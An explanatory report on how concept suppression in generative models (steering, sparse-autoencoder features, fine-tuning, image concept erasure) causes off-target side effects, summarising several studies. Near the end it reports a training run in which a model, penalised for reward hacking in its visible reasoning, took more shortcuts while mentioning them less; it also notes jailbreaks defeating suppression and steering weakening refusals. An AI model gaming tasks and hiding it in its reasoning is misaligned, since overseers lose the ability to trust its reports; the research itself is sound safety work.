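# Off-target side effects of suppressing a concept in a generative model

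## How a concept is suppressed in a text or image model

Generative models are trained on very large collections of text and images, which include insults, gore, private individuals' faces and copyrighted styles. The models can reproduce all of this, so developers intervene to make them express a chosen concept less. For example, they may want a chatbot to use fewer insults or an image generator to produce no nudity. Any such intervention is a suppression, whether it works through the prompt, through training or through a change to the model's internal calculations. Suppression often changes other properties of the output too. A model that has become less toxic may also have become more cheerful, more agreeable or more repetitive, and an image model that can no longer draw one thing may draw similar things badly. These other changes are the side effects, or off-target effects, of suppression.

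### How the models produce text and images

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to the list, so the list after any layer is the original plus all the adjustments so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this running total, the residual stream, as a shared channel that every layer reads from and writes to. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations at that layer. The model uses the final activations to calculate a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The additive design matters for suppression because an engineer can add an extra list of numbers between two layers, and every later layer then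 works from the altered total.

An image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. During training, developers add noise to real pictures and teach a network to predict that noise; at generation time, subtracting the predictions turns pure noise into a picture. In Stable Diffusion, an openly available model that much of the research uses, a text encoder converts the prompt into numbers, and cross-attention layers let each region of the picture draw on each word. The network predicts the noise twice at every step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and then exaggerates the difference. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the rule as

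guided prediction = empty + α × (prompted − empty)

where a guidance scale α above 1 makes the picture follow the prompt more closely.

### Instructions, training and unlearning

The easiest way to suppress a concept is to add an instruction to the prompt, such as one to avoid insults. The instruction changes only the model's input, works only while it remains in the context, and can be strengthened or weakened only by rewording it. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* that prompting often introduces or suppresses a concept better than changes to a model's weights or activations do. Their tests used Google's open Gemma models, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and mostly harmless concepts such as terms related to apple trees. However, more text can undo a prompt's effect. In these tests, jailbreaks, which are prompts written to override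 a model's instructions, defeated the prompt-based suppression, while the interventions that Wu and colleagues had trained withstood them.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, the stored numbers from which the model computes every activation. Developers continue training the model on a smaller set of examples, in this case text free of the unwanted concept, and the change applies to every later request. Its extent depends on the examples and the amount of training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a variant that needs fewer computing resources, keeps the original weights W fixed and trains a small addition to them, giving W + αAB. The multiplier α can be adjusted after training. Wu and colleagues trained additions that strengthen a concept, then used a negative α to weaken it.

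Preference training also changes the weights, but it learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the original model. A coefficient, β, controls how far the new model can move from that copy. To suppress toxicity, developers supply pairs in which the toxic response is the rejected one.

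Several techniques share the goal of unlearning. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, define it for image models as a search for new weights that reliably stop the target concept, preserve quality on harmless prompts and take little computation to find. The definition includes quality on harmless prompts because removing a concept can affect the rest of the model. Literal unlearning means deleting the offending data and retraining from scratch, which usually costs too much. But Barez and colleagues describe a project that trained three language models of 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered text and so kept out knowledge used as a proxy for biological hazards. Most unlearning methods instead fine-tune or edit a finished model.

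### Steering directions

An activation made up of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. Many recognisable concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space; *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among them. Steering means changing the activations along such a direction while the model generates. Much of its appeal is that it usually needs less data than fine-tuning, leaves the weights unchanged and adds little computation.

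The direction itself comes from a comparison. The method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) took a single pair of prompts, for example one expressing love and one expressing hate, and subtracted the activations of one from those of the other at a chosen layer. A single pair carries a good deal of accident, and later work such as *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used averages. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) sets out the recipe: record the activation at the last token of each example, subtract within each pair, and average the differences. The result is the difference of means,

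v = average activation with the concept − average activation without it.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two insulting texts give (5, 4) and (3, 6), which average to (4, 5). Two polite texts give (0, 2) and (2, 0), which average to (1, 1). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by that length gives the unit direction v = (0.6, 0.8).

The simplest way to suppress insults is now to subtract some of this direction from each activation as the model writes:

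h′ = h − αv

For a new activation h = (2, 6), the component along v is h·v = 2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 6. Subtracting αv with α = 2 gives (0.8, 4.4), whose component along v is 4. The engineer chooses α, and the subtraction can overshoot if α is too large. At α = 10, the component would be −4, far below the 1.4 of the average polite text.

Projection removes exactly as much of the direction as the activation contains:

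h′ = h − (h·v)v

For the same h, projection subtracts 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8) and leaves (−1.6, 1.2), whose component along v is zero. Projection has no α to set. The two methods differ most on text that never contained the concept. The activation (4, −3) has no component along v, so projection leaves it unchanged, whereas subtraction with α = 2 moves it to (2.8, −4.6). But projection does change polite text, which in this example normally has a component of 1.4 along v, because it sets that component to zero for all text. Wu and colleagues use a milder version that removes the component only where it is positive.

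Subtraction is often applied at one layer, but projection may be needed at every layer, because later layers can otherwise write the removed component back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) found a direction at layer 40 for an unwanted type of response, the "derail", and projected it out at all 80 layers of the model. This stopped most of the derailing, but 9 cases remained in one half of the experiment and 5 in the other. As a control, the paper projected out a random direction, which preserved the behaviour but still changed the text of 42 out of 50 completions in one half and 44 out of 50 in the other. An intervention can therefore reword most of a model's answers without affecting the target concept, so a difference in wording alone is poor evidence of a systematic side effect.

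Engineers can make a similar edit to the weights once, instead of repeating it during generation. Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, identified a toxic subspace, a small set of directions that toxic responses share, and projected it out of a language model's parameters. They argue that the edit amounts to a denoised version of a single DPO step, which would make training and editing more similar than their procedures suggest. As Barez and colleagues caution, erasure by either method can leave traces of the target or disturb other concepts, because a direction may encode more than the target concept.

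### Sparse autoencoder features

A difference of means requires someone to decide in advance which concept to look for and to collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder supplies candidate directions without that step. It is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few entries at a time:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

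For any given token, most z values are zero. Each dictionary entry is a feature, and researchers interpret it by reading the passages where its z is highest. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), averaging yields one direction for a behaviour researchers have already identified, while the autoencoder yields a dictionary of features to choose from.

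Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, used such features to suppress toxicity in two small open models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They fed a string of profane and derogatory words through the autoencoders, noted which features activated, discarded the irrelevant ones by hand and kept three to eight per layer. They then tried two ways of suppressing a feature. Zeroing sets the feature's z to 0, which removes only its contribution at that token. Subtraction uses the feature's direction as v in the formula above and sets α to a chosen strength (0.5 to 2.5) times the feature's highest activation in the autoencoder's training data.

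Zeroing lowered the average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by about 0.14 in GPT-2 Small and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. Subtraction lowered it much more. At layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, subtraction brought toxicity close to zero at strength 2, but from strength 1.5 upwards nearly all of the model's continuations were incoherent, and incoherent text is rarely toxic. In Gemma, subtraction at full strength brought toxicity to 0.11 and left the model roughly as fluent as before. Goyal and colleagues also tried subtracting only when a toxic feature passed a threshold, either somewhere in the input or at the individual token. In GPT-2 Small, this preserved more fluency but removed less toxicity.

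### Negative prompts and weight edits in image models

A negative prompt suppresses a concept through the guidance rule of a diffusion model. The user names what should not appear, and the noise prediction for that text takes the place of the empty-prompt prediction:

guided prediction = negative + α × (prompted − negative)

Each denoising step then moves the picture towards the wanted prompt and away from the unwanted one. The model's weights stay the same. A single setting, α, controls both how strongly the picture is pushed away from the unwanted prompt and how closely it follows the wanted one, so the user cannot increase one without the other. Some methods avoid this by adding a separate safety term to the guidance. Others alter the numbers that encode the prompt, or have a language model rewrite the prompt before the image model receives it. Mansi and colleagues object that methods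 that steer during generation can multiply the running time and depend heavily on the guidance settings.

Concept erasure more often means a lasting change to the weights. The developer pairs the concept with a replacement, for instance "Van Gogh" with "artist", and fine-tunes the network until its noise prediction for the first matches the original network's prediction for the second. Closed-form methods get there without a training loop. They look for new cross-attention weights W that satisfy

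W × (encoding of "Van Gogh") ≈ W₀ × (encoding of "artist")

where W₀ stands for the old weights, and they solve this directly as a least-squares problem, usually with extra terms that penalise changes to other concepts. How thorough the erasure is depends on the replacement, on which weights the developer opens to change and on the size of those penalties. The approach scales well: Kim and Qi cite one method that removes up to 100 concepts and another that makes more than 1,000 edits at once. An image model still has to draw something when a user asks for the erased concept, so every erasure is also a substitution, and somebody has to choose the substitute.

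### Name-calling and gore in message summaries

Developers often want a model to produce less of a concept without refusing the whole topic. In *Policy Maps* (Lam, Hohman and colleagues, 2025), 12 AI safety practitioners at Apple wrote if-then rules for a hypothetical feature that summarises emails and text messages. Of their 24 rules, ten blocked the summary, ten attached a warning and four suppressed a concept. One of the four let summaries mention death but suppressed graphic violence.

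To carry out such rules, Lam and colleagues used representation fine-tuning on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. The technique leaves the weights unchanged and uses a handful of examples to learn a function that modifies the activations. One of the researchers wrote the example summaries by hand, without the concept, and training took about 24 seconds. The team tested five concepts, including name-calling, graphic violence and discrimination. A second language model judged the summaries and found the unwanted concept in 72% of those from the original model and 31% of those produced after training on five examples.

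One of the test messages was about a bloody photograph. The original summary, written in the first person, described a woman with a chainsaw standing over a severed head. After training on five examples, the summary said only that the sender had seen a violent picture and wanted to remake it. The rule required removing the gore, but it did not require the summary's switch from "I" to "the sender". The summary may have switched because the hand-written examples did so. On a message about the Falkland Islands, where the target was bias, the version trained on three examples mentioned the UK's claim and the version trained on five mentioned Argentina's. Lam and colleagues had the judge model look only for the target concept, so their percentages do not measure what else changes when the concept is removed.

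## What counts as an off-target effect

An off-target effect is a change in any non-target attribute that the intended change does not require. If the intended change does require it, it is an entailed change. The switch from "I" to "the sender" in Lam and colleagues' gore-free summary may be an off-target effect.

An attribute can be anything that a person or a judge model can score across many replies. Sentiment and length are examples, and so is readiness to agree, which researchers can test by putting both sides of a claim to the model. For any such score,

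off-target effect = total change − entailed change

Comparing the original and suppressed models on the same prompts gives the total change. The change entailed by losing the target can only be estimated, because nobody can observe a model that has lost the target and is otherwise identical.

### The insult example

Suppose a chatbot insults the user in 10% of its replies. On a sentiment scale from −1 to +1, the insults average −0.8 and the other replies average +0.1. The overall mean is

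0.1 × (−0.8) + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.01

A perfect suppression would replace every insult with an ordinary reply. The mean would then rise by 0.09 to 0.10, the average for ordinary replies. The chatbot would look more positive only because insults are negative, so this rise is entailed. If the developers measure a mean of 0.30 instead, the extra 0.20 is off-target.

The replies that replaced the insults cannot account for that extra 0.20 by themselves. Even if every one of them scored +1, the mean would reach only 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Replies that were never insults must also have become more positive, so the shift should also appear on prompts that never produced an insult. These prompts give the cleanest test because they had no insults to remove, so the entailed change is zero and any consistent shift is off-target.

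The estimate depends on what counts as an ordinary reply. Insults might occur mostly in response to angry users, where even polite replies average −0.1. The entailed mean would then be 0.08, and the off-target part 0.22. The original model's polite replies to the same prompts are therefore a better baseline than its average reply.

An entailed change can be purely arithmetic. If scores are shares of a whole, lowering one must raise another. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) checked for this after steering a model's stories away from social events. The score for events labelled "internal" rose by 11.62 percentage points at one setting and 15.70 at another. One event could carry several labels, so the scores did not have to add up to 100%, and the paper concludes that steering had changed the mix of events more broadly. That rules out the arithmetic explanation, but part of the rise may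 still be entailed, because an event that is no longer social will usually be about something else.

### Lost capability, damaged text and incomplete removal

A capability is something the model can do when asked, whereas tone and sentiment describe how it writes when more than one way is acceptable. A chatbot that starts failing at arithmetic it used to get right has lost a capability. Researchers often count such losses as side effects. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, define side effects as unintended changes in language quality, task abilities, and safety and reliability. They convert every score so that higher is better, then subtract the steered model's score from the original model's.

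That approach suits capabilities, because getting more sums right is always better. It suits tone less well, since a shift from neutral to cheerful is neither better nor worse in itself, and none of their measures would detect it. Their conversion also discards the sign of the bias scores, so a model that switched from stereotyped answers to equally strong anti-stereotyped ones would appear unchanged. Separating lost capability from off-target effects helps avoid overlooking such neutral changes.

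Too large a steering strength α can push the activations so far from their usual range that the text becomes repetitive or incoherent, as happened in GPT-2 Small when Goyal and colleagues subtracted toxic features. Nearly every score then changes, including sentiment, but we learn little about the suppressed concept from these changes. To avoid this problem, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent for each steering direction, and measured side effects only within that range. In their tests on three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, the effects grew roughly in proportion to the strength, so they did not depend on the model breaking down.

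Some damage is harder to spot because the output is still readable. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines what happens when a developer's standing instructions conflict with a user's request. The researchers steered a model towards the developer's side, and at high strength one reply to an instruction about verb tense passed the automatic check even though its meaning was distorted. In response, they used a stricter measure and read outputs from the high-scoring settings by hand.

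Suppression can also leave some of the target in place. If half the insults survive in the example above, the entailed mean is 0.05 × (−0.8) + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.055. Developers who assumed that every insult was gone would expect 0.10 and might conclude that the chatbot had become gloomier. They should calculate the entailed change from the share of insults they actually removed.

### Three kinds of specificity

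Specificity is the degree to which an intervention changes only its target attribute. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide it into three kinds:

- **General specificity:** the model keeps its fluency and its performance on unrelated tasks.
- **Control specificity:** the model keeps properties closely related to the target, which they call control properties.
- **Robustness specificity:** the control properties also hold on unusual inputs, such as jailbreaks.

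A review of twelve earlier methods and benchmarks found that eight had checked fluency or general performance, two had at least partly checked a control property, and none had checked robustness.

Goyal and Daumé's main case study concerns over-refusal, in which models trained to refuse harmful requests often refuse harmless ones that look similar, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. They steered four open models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, to refuse fewer harmless requests. The control property was refusal of harmful requests. They compared five methods, including difference of means. In the main comparison, each method also used examples of correct refusals so that steering would preserve these refusals.

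Difference-of-means steering worked much as intended on Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters. Compliance on a hard set of harmless requests rose from 52% to 86%. Accuracy fell from 62% to 59% on a general-knowledge test and from 19% to 18% on a mathematics test, and the safety score on harmful requests fell from 0.88 to 0.86, but none of these drops was statistically significant. Other combinations of method and model had larger side effects. One method cut the same model's general-knowledge accuracy by 29 percentage points, and three methods lowered the safety score of a small Llama model by 0.07 or 0.08. Under jailbreaks, steering made all four models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

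A loss of control or robustness specificity is an off-target effect in the sense defined above. A model can stop refusing questions about prop knives without refusing fewer questions about bombs, so the second change is not a necessary part of the first. General specificity mostly concerns lost capability and damaged text. A model could pass all three checks in this case study and still have become more cheerful, because nobody had listed cheerfulness as a property to preserve. Given the jailbreak result, finding no off-target effects on ordinary prompts is also weak evidence that there are none on other kinds of prompt.

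### Hard cases

An effect can be off-target even if users like it. In the insult example, the extra 0.20 of positive sentiment is off-target because removing insults did not require it. The developers may keep it, but if the warmer tone improves user ratings, they should not attribute that improvement to the removal of insults.

Off-target effects are harder to identify when concepts are closely related. One test is to try writing a reply that contains the related concept but not the target. Suppose the target is insults. "Your essay does not answer the question" is critical without being insulting, so if the chatbot no longer criticises anyone's work, that is an off-target effect. Abusive name-calling fails the test because it is a kind of insult, so suppressing insults necessarily suppresses it too. Some sarcastic remarks are insults and others are harmless, so only the loss of the harmless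 ones counts as a side effect.

The same difficulty arises in Ong and colleagues' data. A single pattern explained about 64% of the variation in side effects, in which steering that increased initiative and depth of explanation also reduced conciseness, or the reverse. A reply can hardly explain more and stay just as concise, so some of the side effects they counted were probably entailed. However, response length accounted for at most 19% of the effects.

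A model may also stop mentioning something but keep doing it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how the model reached its result. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to this reasoning.

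Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a run in which terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the course of training. Yet solutions showed 26% more of the characteristics associated with shortcuts, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run. These percentages come from a small run that did not contribute to any production model, so they may not carry over to larger runs.

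How to classify this result depends on the target. The penalty was meant to reduce shortcuts but did not, so the run is a case of failed removal, and the model's reduced openness about its shortcuts is an off-target effect. If Google had wanted only less talk of shortcuts, the suppression would have succeeded and the additional shortcuts would be the side effect. Anyone who counted only mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty worked.

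### Does the definition need the developer's intention?

Google's figures would count as a failure under one aim and a success under another, which supports defining off-target effects by intention, as Goyal and Daumé do when they ask whether steering affects only the "intended target property". On this view, an effect can be called "unrelated" only once someone has stated the aim. A drop in refusals is a success if the requests were harmless and a danger if they were not, and no one can tell from the model's outputs alone which drop the developer wanted. The control properties also depend on the aim. In their second case study, Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on a supplied document over their own memory, and the property to preserve was accuracy on questions that came without a document, which has nothing to do with refusal.

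The weakness of this definition is that intentions can be vague, and developers can revise them after seeing the results. A company whose chatbot has become more flattering could say that it had always wanted a friendlier product, and the flattery would no longer count as a side effect, even though the model had not changed. Two companies could also make the same edit and report different side effects because they had different aims.

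Off-target effects can be defined purely statistically. Ong and colleagues listed 67 behaviours, steered a model along the direction for one of them, and had a judge model score the replies on all 67. They counted any statistically significant change in another behaviour as a side effect. Other researchers can repeat this procedure without having to decide which changes were intended. It can also reveal changes that a developer would not have thought to look for and that a short list of control properties would miss.

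The statistical definition counts entailed changes as side effects, as the trade-off between depth and conciseness shows. The number of side effects reported also depends on the size of the experiment. The smallest effect that Ong and colleagues could detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points on a four-point scale, and a larger study of the same model could detect smaller effects and so report more of them. The method also still depends on intention, because someone chose the 67 behaviours and decided which one each steering direction was meant to change. Without an intended target, no change can be classed as a side effect.

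The two definitions work best at different stages. Before testing, developers need to state their intention once, specifying the target and the changes that its removal requires. They can then measure which other attributes have changed. In the insult example, they might write that the chatbot should stop insulting users but criticise their work as severely as before. If its criticism then becomes milder, that is an off-target effect, even if the developers later decide they prefer it.

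## How widespread the side effects are in language models

Four studies from 2024 to 2026 examined how common off-target effects are by steering one attribute of a model and measuring many others. All four found off-target effects, and the two largest found them across a wide range of behaviours. But most of the models were small, and only some of the interventions suppressed anything harmful.

### Gender, age and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet

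The earliest of the four, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), tested Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. The researchers picked 29 sparse autoencoder features, most connected with social bias or politics, such as sexist beliefs, racism, opposition to abortion and neutrality. They added each feature's direction to the activations at strengths from −20 to 20, where a negative strength suppresses the feature. They then used multiple-choice tests to measure the model's knowledge, its social biases and its opinions on abortion and immigration.

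Steering any of the features the researchers used between −5 and 5 had little effect on the model's knowledge scores. Accuracy fell sharply outside that range, so they looked for side effects only within it. Moving a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10%. It also raised the age bias score by 13%, although the feature responds to discussions of gender bias and not especially to discussions of age.

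Strengthening the feature labeled as awareness of gender bias led to more bias, and one pair of replies suggests why. When asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, the original model offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". With the feature at strength 5, the model gave a single ending with "she" and explained that women have historically dominated nursing. The label describes the passages in which the feature is active, and a feature that is active on a topic may push the model's answers about that topic in either direction.

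The effects on political answers were larger. Moving an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as intended, but it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. People can oppose abortion without opposing immigration, so the second shift is off-target. A feature for the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers raised anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points. Even a feature for political neutrality, which moved anti-abortion answers from 32% to a balanced 50%, raised anti-immigration answers by 24 points.

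Some broad effects were welcome. Two features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, lowered bias scores in all nine categories the researchers tested. Raising the multiple-perspectives feature from 0 to 5 cut age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on the bias test. A developer who wants to reduce every kind of bias might choose such a feature because its effects are broad.

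Anthropic sampled ten answers per question, which makes small changes hard to tell from noise, but the larger political shifts are too big for sampling noise to explain. The study tested 29 features out of millions and cannot show how often a randomly chosen feature would produce such a shift. Its multiple-choice questions also did not measure tone.

### Side effects of prompting

The study's appendix, *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024), tested whether steering is unusually crude because it changes the activations directly. The researchers gave the same model written instructions to hold a particular view of abortion, then asked it about both abortion and immigration.

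| Instructed view of abortion | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.1% | 40.9% |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Mixed | 46.5% | 34.2% |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0% | 51.5% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.1% | 48.5% |

Switching from the "generally for" instruction to the "generally against" one raised anti-abortion answers by about 70 points and anti-immigration answers by about 35, so the side effect was about half the size of the intended effect. Steering with the anti-abortion feature gave a ratio of 43% (21.6 points versus 50), so on this comparison prompting was no more specific than steering. The prompts' side effects were also hard to predict. The instruction to strongly support abortion rights produced far more anti-immigration answers than the milder version did.

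Yang and colleagues later compared prompting with a range of steering methods on two models, using their combined score for losses in language quality, task abilities and safety. No steering method affected the target more than prompting did without also causing larger side effects. For most methods, both the intended effect and the side effects grew with strength. Prompting is therefore a useful baseline. A developer who wants to justify steering as more specific should show that it has smaller side effects than an instruction that changes the target equally.

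### Suppressing stereotypes in fine-tuned models

Many of the features in the Claude study had little to do with harm. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a clearer case of suppression by steering models away from social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, which have learned only to continue text, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotypes.

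An overall score can hide this failure. Suppose a fine-tuned model completes 100 sentences, of which 50 are stereotyped, 30 contradict a stereotype and 20 are irrelevant. After steering, the counts are 48, 48 and 4. Only two stereotyped completions have disappeared, but bias appears to have fallen sharply because the share of completions that contradict a stereotype has risen from 30% to 48%. Most of that increase came from the irrelevant completions. Developers need to count each kind of output separately to notice this.

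Raedler and colleagues presented this work at a workshop for small-scale research, and it covers only social bias. It still matters for suppression in practice because the chatbots people use are fine-tuned, and a steering method that looks specific in a pretrained model may not be specific in the chatbot built from it.

### Safety behaviours across three models

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) assembled 18 datasets to test whether suppressing one harm makes a model less safe in other ways. Their main experiments used Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They steered each model towards five targets: less of two kinds of hallucination (making things up), less of two kinds of social bias, and fewer refusals. After each intervention they measured the other behaviours, including reasoning, honesty, moral judgement, political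 opinions and social behaviours. The social behaviours were sycophancy, favouring the developer's own products, claiming human traits and trying to befriend users to keep them talking.

They used two formulas, which apply to scores between 0 and 1. The first measures the intended change on the tests of the target:

effectiveness = average of (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

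The denominator is the room left for improvement. If a model improves from 0.80 to 0.90, it has closed half of the gap to a perfect score, so its effectiveness is 0.5. The second formula measures the changes on all the other tests:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

Suppose three other scores change by +0.10, −0.02 and 0. The average of the squares is about 0.0035, and its square root is 0.059, or 5.9 percentage points. Squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling out and gives large changes extra weight. It also makes small random changes add to the total instead of averaging away.

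The table shows entanglement for the interventions against hallucination and bias, combined across the three models and five steering methods. The percentages in brackets are the share of the squared change that came from scores getting worse. Political opinions are left out because neither direction counts as worse.

| Behaviour affected | Steering against hallucination | Steering against bias |
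|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | 6.9 points (90%) | 3.4 points (93%) |
| Social behaviours | 4.2 points (62%) | 3.7 points (67%) |
| Honesty and factuality | 3.1 points (61%) | 3.1 points (76%) |
| Social bias | 2.9 points (83%) | target |
| Hallucination | target | 2.2 points (52%) |
| Reasoning | 1.1 points (91%) | 0.8 points (85%) |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 0.8 points (70%) | 0.7 points (87%) |

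Reasoning changed by less than 2 points whatever the target, so a developer who checked only reasoning would have missed most of the drift. Siu and colleagues describe social behaviours as the most vulnerable group, but that ranking depends heavily on their tests of removing refusals, which changed social behaviours by 12.9 points. When they steered against hallucination, moral judgement changed more than social behaviours did.

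The intended effects on bias were small. No method closed more than 20% of the gap to a perfect bias score. For a model that starts at 80%, that is a gain of at most 4 points, about the same size as the shift of 3 or 4 points in social behaviours.

Random variation probably accounts for part of these figures. Each social behaviour had only about 110 test prompts, so four changed answers can move a score by 3.6 points. But across all the interventions, scores worsened in 515 cases, improved in 343 and stayed the same in 132, and the harmful changes made up 84% of the total squared change. Chance alone is unlikely to produce this imbalance, because random changes should help about as often as they harm.

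The direction of a side effect could also differ between models. Steering against intrinsic hallucination, in which a model contradicts the text it has been given, moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Across models, the shifts from hallucination steering ranged from 25% rightward to 28% leftward. These figures are based on the probabilities each model assigned to a left-leaning and a right-leaning option. The researchers used probabilities because about two-thirds of Llama's written answers to the political questions were invalid. The shifts may therefore not match what a user would read.

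In a further experiment, the researchers steered the models towards better moral judgement. Llama's score rose by up to 21.2%, but two of the most effective methods also made it more biased, although one would probably expect better moral judgement to reduce bias.

### Filters and conditional steering

The choice of method affected the side effects as well. Two of the five methods project out a difference of means. One sets the component along the direction to zero, while the other resets it to the average for text without the concept:

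h′ = h − (h·v)v + (m·v)v

Here m is the average activation without the concept. In the earlier insult example, polite text had an average component of 1.4, so this version would set the component to 1.4 instead of 0. The other three methods add a multiple of a direction. No method was best for every target, and two methods with the same target could have opposite side effects. When the researchers steered Llama to invent fewer facts, one method also made it contradict supplied texts less often, while another made it contradict them more often.

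Siu and colleagues also compared three ways of limiting an intervention. Their standard setting used a filter based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL divergence = sum of p × log(p / q)

where p and q are the two models' probabilities for each possible next token. The researchers ran each candidate intervention on ordinary, harmless instructions and rejected it if the average divergence exceeded 0.1. This still permits noticeable changes. If the original model is evenly split between two words and the steered model favours one by 70% to 30%, the divergence is about 0.09, which passes.

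The second setting had no filter and used whichever layer and strength changed the target most. It reduced hallucination further than the standard setting, but removing the filter often more than doubled entanglement. The third setting, conditional steering, also had no filter, but it intervened only when a prompt's activations were similar enough to a reference direction. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective setting and added only a little entanglement.

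Conditional steering worked less well against bias. The bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used for calibration, so the intervention often switched on when it should not have. Even an intervention that switches on at the right time can affect other behaviors. Conditionally steering Llama against intrinsic hallucination made it much more likely to agree with toxic statements about demographic groups.

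### How many behaviours move together

The 18 datasets cover behaviours that matter for safety but few ordinary qualities of writing. Ong and colleagues covered more of these qualities in their set of 67 behaviours, which includes empathy, conciseness, use of examples and detection of harmful intent. They used two Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the behaviours responded reliably to steering, and they steered each of these in turn.

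Every steered model answered 96 prompts, which ranged from coding problems to angry complaints. The researchers used five strengths and took four replies at each, and a judge model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt and behaviour, they fitted a straight line to the scores:

slope = sum of (α − average α) × score / sum of (α − average α)²

Suppose the strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average scores for empathy are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The slope is 0.1 points per unit of strength, so the total shift over the 4-unit range is 0.4 points. Averaging the slopes over all the prompts gives one entry in a matrix with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Filling the matrix took about 128,000 replies per model.

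Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, depending on the model, so steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median significant shift was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, but this control covered just six entries of the matrix. The researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, so only about 5% of the significant results should be false positives.

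The shifts are measured from the strongest suppression to the strongest amplification. A developer who only suppresses a behaviour starts from the middle of that range. Because the effects were roughly proportional to strength, the typical shift would be about half as large, or 0.10 to 0.13 points. The Claude results need the same caution because they compare −5 with 5.

The number of side effects also varied with the steered behaviour. In the smaller Gemma model, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed nine. The largest shifts exceeded one point. In the two larger models, more than a fifth of the significant shifts exceeded half a point.

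Some of these effects follow from the steered concept itself, especially in the pattern described earlier, which runs from elaborate to terse replies and explains about 64% of the variation. For example, steering the smaller Gemma model towards minimal answers lowered its score for giving examples by 0.92 points. However, overlap between the judge's definitions is not enough to produce the pattern by itself, because the leading pattern in ordinary replies from the unsteered models explained only 9% to 10% of the variation in scores.

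By a rough calculation, side effects would still be common without this pattern. In 43% to 50% of the significant pairs, most of the effect came from something else. Even if all the other significant pairs were entailed, which is too strict an assumption, about 14% of all pairs would remain in the smaller Gemma model and about 25% in the other two.

In 18% to 26% of the pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs. For example, steering the smaller Gemma model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A developer therefore cannot infer the effect of suppressing one behaviour from an experiment that steered the other. This asymmetry also limits forecasts based on how similar two steering directions are.

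All these scores depend on a judge model. A second judge from another company ranked replies very similarly (correlation 0.93), but two models can make the same mistakes. The check against human judgement was weaker. One author corrected ratings that a language model had drafted for 15 behaviours, and the judge met the researchers' standard for agreement on only four. Empathy was one of them, so its results are more trustworthy than most.

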